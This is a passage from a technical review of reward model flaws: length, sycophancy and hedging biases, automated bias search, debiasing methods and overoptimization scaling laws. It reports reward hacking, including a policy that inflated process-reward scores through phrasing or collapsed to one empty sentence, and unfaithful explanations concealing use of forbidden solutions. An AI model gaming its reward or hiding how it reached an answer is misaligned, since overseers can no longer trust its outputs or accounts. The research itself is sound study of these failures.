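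The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the version structured as a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models were fairly close to that, but the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

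The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences on the same rewritten pairs, so the models tended to favor features that people mildly disliked.

The training data explains part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, labelers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. If nothing else separated the answers, a 65.5% preference would correspond to a score gap of 0.64. Because the higher score wins however small the gap, a bonus of that size can decide almost every comparison between answers of similar quality, even though the labelers' preference was mild.

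The models' bias toward length is harder to explain this way. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter version. The models may have picked up the bias from their base models, or from other features that correlate with length.

The 39.4% figure is uncertain because the human raters agreed on length and sycophancy about as often as if they had voted at random. Their average agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Random votes would give 71% to 75%, depending on how individual tie votes count. Disagreement with the majority on any one pair therefore means little for these two features. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%. The difference between 60.1% and 33.7% on length is stronger evidence,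 since random voting would have pushed the human figure toward 50%.

The study measures departures from human preferences, and the rewrites were not meant to change whether an answer was right. It therefore gives only indirect evidence about correctness, by showing that features unrelated to correctness can change the score.

### Answers the model can't check

A preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a scorer that cannot reason will therefore learn surface features that correlate with winning. A standard reward model has little opportunity to reason because it writes nothing before giving a score. This explanation is an argument rather than a measured result, but it fits the finding in *Confidence as a Reward* that models that are better at math are also better at grading it.

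*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B tends to score answers higher when they contain invented details. Language models rewrote answers to questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened, adding specific, invented details. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, a gap that corresponds to a predicted 93% preference for the rewritten answer. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the rewritten answer only 16% of the time. A reward model can detect that one answer is more specific than another even when it can't determine whether the event happened.

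### Score gaps and the probability of being right

A predicted probability is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Among all pairs in which a model predicts a 69% preference for one answer, labelers should choose that answer 69% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated preference prediction does not directly measure correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that developers who need a probability of correctness have to add a separate calibration step.

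In the two-feature model, when one answer is correct and the other is incorrect, the higher-scoring answer is always right if the score gap is 1.0 and always wrong if it is 0.5. Both gaps could still predict the labelers' choices perfectly.

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Peng and colleagues used half of a set of RM-Bench pairs to fit a curve that converts score gaps into probabilities, and the other half to test it. The average calibration error was 2.76 percentage points for WildReward and 8.81 for ArmoRM, an older model. Large gaps were a useful sign of correctness, since keeping only the pairs with a WildReward gap above 0.2, about half of them, raised accuracy to 87%. However, the test used only pairs with matching styles, and the two-feature model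 makes no mistakes on such pairs.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' calibration with their accuracy on RewardBench 2. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the link was weakest for math and precise instructions. The paper suggests that in these domains a small error can make the whole answer wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well. The result is tentative, partly because the paper's formula for converting scores to probabilities omits the exponentials that Bradley-Terry scores require.

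Balashankar and colleagues call reward models "typically miscalibrated" in a different sense. They scored 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and compared the scores with the answers' ranks. The relationship varied by prompt, so the same gap in score can mean a large difference in rank on one prompt and a small one on another. They therefore replace each score with the share of sampled answers that scored lower. This puts prompts on a common scale but keeps the order of the answers, so a wrong answer that outscored a correct one still ranks above it.

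### Answers unlike the training data

No set of preference pairs covers every kind of answer. Wang and colleagues found that on questions about politics, the Skywork model tended to give higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. During the search, this spacing raised the score by 0.41 points on average, but the judge preferred the oddly spaced version only 3% of the time. Few training pairs probably contain such text, so the model had little chance to learn to penalize it. The researchers acknowledge that a policy that starts with normal spacing may never discover this flaw.

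Other features are much easier for a policy to find. In the two-feature example, training would soon lead the policy to write out steps in every answer. Every answer would then get the same bonus for steps, and the reward model would again rank answers by correctness. But length, flattery and detail come in degrees, so a policy can keep increasing them until its answers look unlike anything in the training pairs.

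A fixed reward model can remain useful for at least a short time. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts, using a fixed WildReward model to score new answers from the current policy. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, and its score on competition math problems rose from 49.6 to 51.6. When they instead sampled all the answers from the starting model before training, the average reached only 58.6. They suggest that these answers no longer matched the policy's current output, though this run also used four answers per prompt instead of eight.

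### Searching for biases automatically

A researcher who wants to test for a bias usually has to think of it first. Wang and colleagues automated this step for the Skywork model, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They had language models write prompts on 20 topics. Several open models answered the prompts, and the Skywork model scored the answers. Another language model then looked for features that were more common in high-scoring answers.

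The researchers tested each proposed feature by having a language model add it to an answer or remove it with minimal edits. They counted a feature as a bias if it raised the average reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the version without it. The search kept the strongest candidates, generated variations on them and repeated the test. It found the triple spacing by starting from a proposal about typing errors. Typing errors lowered the reward, but a later variation with extra spaces raised it.

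The researchers checked the surviving candidates on new prompts, with edits by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to reduce the chance that one model's editing habits had caused the result. They also removed duplicates and any features that didn't seem undesirable to people. Of the 17 candidates that remained, 10 passed a final test on unseen prompts. These included:

- quoting an official without a citation
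- claiming to learn continuously from interactions
- telling believers in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible skepticism
- describing the mistakes that get people caught when they do something unethical

Some of the others are debatable, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer who is distressed.

As a check on the method, the researchers also measured known formatting biases. Lists made almost no difference across a broad mix of prompts but added 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides, so an average over all prompts can hide a strong bias on one type of request. They separately planted biases in a reward signal to test whether the first step of the search would find them. It often did, but less reliably when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the relevant feature.

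The search covered a single reward model and relied on artificial prompts and a language model's judgment. The 10 biases do not measure how often the model prefers a wrong answer. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar approach to LLM judges. It uses a second model to propose new biases from the judge's behavior, then tests them on separate data.

### How much better data and stronger models help

There is good evidence that these findings partly reflect poor datasets or weak base models. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the much larger Skywork model built on Gemma 2. When the correct answer had the more elaborate style, WildReward was slightly less accurate, at 83.5% against 88.9%. A model that gives less weight to style would show this pattern. Peng and colleagues credit feedback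 from real users, who often complain about long but wrong answers. The newer base model, Qwen3, may also have helped.

Targeted data can reduce a known bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the original RewardBench barely changed. Only the improvements on jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance. On structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about four or five points, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also reports that training on labeled biases reduces them while largely preserving general accuracy, both in scoring models and in judges that write their verdicts. *The Judge Can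 Debias Itself* (2026) reports that recent models used as prompted judges can correct some of their own biases without further training.

Calibration can improve too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduced calibration error on RewardBench from 26.7% for its Qwen 2.5 baseline to 5.2% and raised accuracy from 69.6% to 90.9%.

A reward model can get better at predicting labelers' choices without getting better at judging correctness. Oprea and Bâra raised their best ROC-AUC on HH-RLHF to 0.84 by giving the models four extra inputs, including the answer's length and a toxicity score. These inputs help predict what labelers chose, but they could also make a model rely more on length.

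The automatic search is the strongest evidence that better data hasn't solved the problem, because the model with those 10 biases had the highest score on a leading benchmark. Targeted training also requires someone to identify the bias first. For math and code, an answer key can supply pairs in which a plain correct answer is preferred to an elaborate wrong one. Where labelers can't check the answers, collecting more of their comparisons would repeat their mistakes.

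## When visible reasoning earns more reward than a correct answer

Presentation alone can raise or lower a solution's reward, and researchers can measure the effect with controlled edits like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

### Scoring a solution without its question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such edits to study what mathematical reward models respond to. They tested two process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3.1, one that scores whole solutions and one that scores individual steps. All four estimate the probability that a solution is correct, unlike the preference-trained models in the previous section.

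A small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each question in four math benchmarks. The smaller Skywork model scored every solution as written and again after an edit to the question or the solution, and the researchers recorded the size of the change but not its direction. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting the second half of the steps often changed them much more, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most. Swapping in a different question had a moderate effect, while replacing the question's numbers with random ones had a large effect, especially on GSM8K.

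They then had reward models choose the best of several solutions based on the edited text. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks.

| What the reward model read | Qwen 7B policy, best of 16, Skywork 1.5B | Qwen 7B policy, best of 16, Skywork 7B | Llama 1B policy, best of 8, whole-solution model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
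| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 |

For the Qwen policy, selection added only two or three points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 0.2 to 0.4 points. For the Llama policy, selection added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so the question accounted for more than a quarter of the gain. With the wrong question attached, selection did slightly worse than no selection.

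Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the question. The evidence that they judge consistency is better than the evidence that they don't judge whether the solution follows from the question. A written solution usually repeats the question's numbers and says what it is calculating, so a person who saw only the solution could also catch most arithmetic mistakes. Changing the numbers in the question makes the old solution wrong, so a good reward model's score should change a lot.

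Deleting the question completely hides the mistake of correctly answering a different question. For example, if a problem asks for the price after a 20% discount and the solution correctly computes the amount of the discount, every line of the solution is true, and the answer is wrong only because the question asked for the price. The study does not report how often such solutions win.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report whether the scores rose or fell. They had GPT-4o edit thousands of math problems and solutions, then scored them with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, another process reward model. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the numbers in the question lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Removing the question lowered it by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Both models therefore compare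 the solution with the question when the question is included.

The two models differed more in detecting bad logic. When GPT-4o inserted an unfounded assumption into a step, Qwen's average score fell by 0.78, but Skywork's fell by only 0.15. Rewording a solution, or changing its length without changing the mathematics, moved the averages by 0.04 or less, so on ordinary text wording had little effect on either model's scores.

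### Concise, verbose and hedged answers

A solution's length can affect its score from a preference-trained reward model as much as whether its answer is correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average) per problem. The same model expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against the original correct solution and against the expanded one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the correct solution scored higher.

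| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 | 56.2 |

The DeBERTa model, by far the oldest, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% on verbose solutions therefore reflects a preference for longer solutions.

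The newer models have the opposite bias. The last one in the table, which Malik and colleagues trained while building RewardBench 2, fell 25 points to barely above chance when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to stop reward models from favoring long answers. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions and may have added some mistakes, but those mistakes probably don't explain most of the drop, because a fix for length alone (described below) recovered much of it.

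The researchers tested hedging on four sets of questions covering arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared plain answers with the same answers after an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". Ideally, a reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one and a plain incorrect one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

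On the GSM8K questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one 73.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the plain one higher more than 99% of the time. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

A user's opinion can also change which answer a reward model ranks highest. Fein and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had the lowest rate, and the model from Malik and colleagues had a rate of 58%.

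Deference explains only part of this. When the user suggested the correct option, the Llama-based Skywork model still switched away from it 11% of the time and DeBERTa 40% of the time, so some rankings were so fragile that almost any change in the prompt could reverse them. The model from Malik and colleagues shows deference more clearly, since its rankings matched 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones.

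### Steps that add score but no reasoning

Process reward models can give a badly wrong step a high score, even though having to score every step should make them harder to mislead. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The process reward model scored that step 0.973 out of 1, and the solution ended in a wrong answer.

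In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) measured how form affects step scores by editing 4,687 math solutions without changing their answers. Llama 3 70B wrote the solutions, and the researchers had it add an error in the middle of about half of them. They then made three kinds of edit: adding steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and inserting words such as "clearly". The table gives the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

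| Process reward model | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

An edit that raised every solution's score equally would not change their ranking, so Shihab and colleagues also measured the correlation between score and correctness. For Math-Shepherd, it fell from 0.38 to 0.25 after padding and to 0.23 after reordering, while neutral filler text lowered it by only 0.01. Confident words lowered it by 0.02 or less for every model. RLHFlow's stability doesn't show that it is accurate, because its correlation was only 0.10 before any edits.

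Simple arithmetic explains how padding can raise a score. Suppose a developer averages the step scores of a solution. If the solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r*, and the policy adds *m* steps with an average score of *s*, the solution's score changes by

m / (k + m) × (s − r)

If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, with the error in the third, their average is 0.70. Adding four restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.80 without fixing the error. Padding lowers the average if the restatements score worse than the original steps, as happened on average with Math-Shepherd.

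Using the lowest step score instead of the average would leave this solution at 0.3. Tiwari and colleagues scored solutions this way with the Qwen model, and they lengthened existing steps instead of adding new ones. Both choices probably help explain why they found almost no reward for wordiness.

Letting a language model write out its judgment may help too. Shihab and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to assess the steps, and none of the three edits lowered its correlation with correctness by more than 0.014. However, some LLM judges accept text that looks like reasoning but has no content, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors.

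### What a policy learns from step scores

Researchers made the edits described so far, and a policy might never make them. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen 2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The only reward came from the Skywork process reward model of the same size. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems never exceeded about 4%.

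They then looked for the source of the extra reward. On problems from the 2025 competition, which the policy had not trained on, the starting model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered their score to 0.472. This drop of 0.169 is 43% of the total gain of 0.395.

Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Unless the smaller model is much more sensitive to wording, training had led the policy to phrasings that the smaller model scored especially highly, and a test on ordinary text would have missed them.

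The other 57% of the gain survived a change of wording, but it could come from other features of form, such as the number of steps or the layout, rather than better reasoning. Accuracy was too low for much of the gain to reflect real improvement. The experiment was also a hard case, because a policy that almost never solves a problem gives the reward model few correct solutions to reinforce. Xu and colleagues found that the same Skywork model did slightly better than chance at selecting answers when the policy was much stronger and the problems were easier.

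Training against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ended in outright collapse, with the policy writing one introductory sentence that contained no mathematics and therefore no wrong step.

### Explanations written for the scorer

A model's account of how it reached an answer can also look convincing without being accurate. A reward model scores that account without access to the computation behind the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created situations in which an honest account would earn less reward.

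In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice algebra problems. Its prompt contained worked solutions, including one for the problem it had to answer, and an instruction not to use them. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention the solutions and lower scores to correct answers that admitted using them. This penalized breaking the instruction, but the reward model could detect violations only from the text, so the easiest way to score well was to use the solution and not mention it.

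With one sample per problem, the model answered 74.7% correctly and admitted using the solutions in 2.2% of its explanations. When the reward model chose the best of 16 samples, accuracy rose to 93.3% and admissions fell to 1.2%. Much of the gain in accuracy was legitimate, because selection also helped when the prompt did not contain the relevant solution. Having the solution raised accuracy by 17.0 points with one sample and 15.1 with 16. Selection therefore favored explanations that didn't mention the forbidden solutions, but it didn't increase the benefit of having them.

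The forbidden behavior increased more clearly in a second task. The model was told to fill a blank with a male or female pronoun in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, without relying on stereotypes. Choosing the best of 16 samples raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.9% to 73.1%. Replacing the occupation with a neutral word lowered that share by 7.9 points with one sample and by 23.1 points with 16.

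Ferreira and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimization, using the reward model to label the pairs. They called an explanation unfaithful if the answer matched the forbidden cue and changed when they removed the cue, but the explanation didn't admit using it. Taking the majority result over 16 samples, they found that unfaithful explanations rose from 12.7% to 26.0% on the pronoun task and from 27.6% to 39.0% on the algebra task. The effect depended on the reward model and the sampling method. The pronoun figure stayed at about 12% with a smaller Skywork reward model, and the algebra figure barely changed under the larger reward model when they sampled one deterministic answer per problem.

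Their remedy gives the reward model evidence about how the policy reached its answer. They run the prompt again without the cue, and if the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response saying that the policy used the cue. The reward model then scores the response with this sentence included. Training on these scores cut unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task from 26.0% to between 11% and 15%, depending on the rule for adding the sentence. On the algebra task, it cut them only from 39.0% to about 34%. The method works only if developers know in advance which cue a policy might misuse and can remove it.

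### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues try to remove a bias from a reward model's activations, the list of internal numbers that its output layer converts into a score. They collect pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as a concise and a verbose correct solution to the same problem. They average the activations for each group, and the difference between the averages gives a direction associated with the feature. For every new answer, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along that direction:

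new activations = h − α (p · h) p

Here *h* is the original list, *p* is the direction scaled to length one, and *p* · *h* measures how far *h* extends along *p*. Setting α to 1 entirely removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*. This doesn't require retraining the reward model.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the score is their sum. A long wrong answer at (3, 0) scores 3, and a short correct one at (1, 1) scores 2. Removing the length direction changes these to (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the correct answer now scores higher. In a real model, length and correctness may share a direction, and then removing it also removes information about correctness.

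The method corrected length bias well in most of the models that penalized verbosity. Accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the model from Malik and colleagues and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, with almost no change on concise ones. The Llama-based Skywork model improved by only about two points. DeBERTa lost its preference for length and fell to 46.6% on verbose solutions, since removing the bias could not give it the ability to check mathematics.

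Removing a hedging direction reduced the average penalty on hedged correct answers from 22.6 percentage points to nearly zero, but it also weakened the justified preference for plain correct answers. Before the removal, the Llama-based Skywork model always preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one on the GSM8K questions it ranked correctly. Afterward, it did so 60% of the time.

The length repair had small effects on broader tests. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the model from Malik and colleagues lost 1.9 points. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. So a bias can look severe in a test built to expose it but matter much less when the candidates all come from one policy and have similar lengths.

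Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. They infer that the reward models represent agreement with the user along much the same direction as useful information.

Song and colleagues also intervene in process reward models, but they start from the errors instead of a suspected bias. They break the activations into thousands of features and look for those that differ most between high-scoring incorrect steps and all other steps. They then score each step repeatedly, with these features set to a range of typical values, and average the scores. In a search that builds solutions step by step, this raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Altering random features had almost no effect on scores. But the adjustment lowered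 the scores of high-scoring incorrect steps by only about 0.04 on average, and a reduction of that size would leave the impossible step above at more than 0.9.

### When pressure moves to another feature

Length, confidence and flattery are correlated, so training a policy to reduce one may increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make this objection to repairs that target one bias at a time, including their own, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper from an overlapping team. The correlation can be negative. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, so shorter answers sound more confident. The researchers also compared eight language models' replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

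They trained Llama 3.2 3B against the Llama-based Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the strongest setting, the penalty was 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Compared with runs without the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not clearly change.

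Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. This is good evidence that correcting one bias can make answers worse. It is weaker evidence that the penalty did so by shifting pressure onto confidence, because confidence rose by only 0.04 and a strong penalty on length could reduce accuracy directly, by teaching the policy to leave out useful working.

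In their main theoretical result, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such side effects, even if the test includes perfect information about the true quality of every answer on it. For example, suppose a repaired reward model adds points for correctness and for confident wording, and a developer uses it to train two policies. The first varies in how often it is right but always sounds equally confident, so training can only make it more accurate. The second varies mostly in how confident it sounds, so training makes it sound more confident. The reward model and its benchmark score are the same in both cases.

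A re-examination of two published repairs shows that reducing length bias across prompts can still leave a bias among answers to the same prompt. One repair fits a curve to the relation between length and score and subtracts that curve from the score. Over a pool of answers to many prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But the four newer reward models then scored shorter answers to the same prompt higher, and on GSM8K the accuracy of the solutions selected using one of them fell by 3.6 points. The activation method worked better, improving the quality of selected answers for four of five reward models and reducing it for one.

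Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on the answers that a policy produces after optimization, with at least two different starting policies. They also recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had all of this evidence. Twelve had evidence of better results from an optimized policy, but no measurements of which other features had changed.

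## From ranking accuracy to better answers

A reward model can rank 98% of pairs correctly and still choose a wrong answer nearly half the time. Suppose 50% of a policy's answers to a question are correct, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but overrated. The reward model scores every correct answer above the plainly wrong ones and below the overrated ones. A randomly picked wrong answer is plainly wrong 49 times out of 50, so pairwise accuracy is 98% when each pair has one correct and one wrong answer.

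In best-of-N sampling, the winner is correct if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no overrated ones. The chance of drawing no overrated answers is 0.99^N, but this includes the 0.49^N chance that all N are plainly wrong. The chance of a correct winner is therefore

0.99^N − 0.49^N

| N | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct winner | 50% | 74% | 93% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

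Up to N = 6, a larger sample helps because it is more likely to contain a correct answer. Beyond that, increasing N mainly raises the chance of including an overrated answer, and one is enough to spoil the result. A sample of 64 contains at least one overrated answer 47% of the time.

Pairwise accuracy determines the result only when N is 2. If a share *p* of the answers is correct and pairwise accuracy is *a*, choosing the better-scoring of two answers raises the share of correct ones by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1), which is 24 points here. For larger samples, errors at the top of the score range matter most, but pairwise accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose a second reward model never overrates a wrong answer but scores a fifth of the correct ones below every wrong one. Its pairwise accuracy is only 80%, and with two samples it picks a correct answer 65% of the time, against 74% for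 the first model. With 16 samples, it picks a correct answer 99.97% of the time, because at least one of the 16 is nearly always a correct answer that it scores properly. The first model, with 98% pairwise accuracy, manages only 85%.

Training on the scores has the same weakness. Suppose the three kinds of answer score 0 (plainly wrong), 1 (correct) and 2 (overrated), and training reaches the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. That policy weights each answer's original probability by e^(score/β). As β falls and the penalty weakens, the share of correct answers rises from 71% at β = 1 to 78% at 0.5, then drops to 47% at 0.25 and to less than one in a million at 0.05. Real runs stop well before that point, so developers need to know how far they can push training before the answers get worse.

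### The overoptimization laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments to track quality throughout an optimization run would be too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

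They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone. An answer that outscores a share *u* of the policy's answers becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely after selection. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of samples. In reinforcement learning, the researchers estimated the divergence from the trained policy.

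With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two formulas described the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve for each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve is a parabola in *d*. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually.

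In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 0.63, with about 12 samples. Halving β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400 samples but only doubles the score there, to 1.25. A modestly more robust reward model can therefore support much more searching.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, but it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be correct very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

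The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55).

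Larger reward models performed better. In best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell as size increased, so policies trained with larger reward models reached higher gold scores before the decline. More preference data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

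The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize sooner. It started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. It made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. The researchers caution that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

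Their explanation for the two constants separates noise from a more harmful kind of error. Suppose a proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

points of gold score. With equal variances, that is half a point. Noise of this kind makes selection less efficient but never makes a higher proxy score a bad sign, so it can't explain why gold scores eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. The overrated 1% in the opening example has the same effect, since those answers matter little in an ordinary sample and dominate a heavily selected one. The formulas don't prove this account, because a curve can fit well for other reasons.

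The gold scorer is also a learned model and makes errors. The experiments measure how far a small reward model's scores diverge from a larger one's under optimization, so they can't detect mistakes that both models make, such as a shared preference for confident wrong answers. Gao and colleagues note that their setup also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

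### Later tests of the laws

The reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses the trained policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in *d*, the shape of the best-of-N law, fit about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate more clearly than either exact formula. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

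How the peak depends on the amount of preference data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit and tested it. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of gold scores, and *p* the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. In their model, the improvement in gold score can't exceed

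σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

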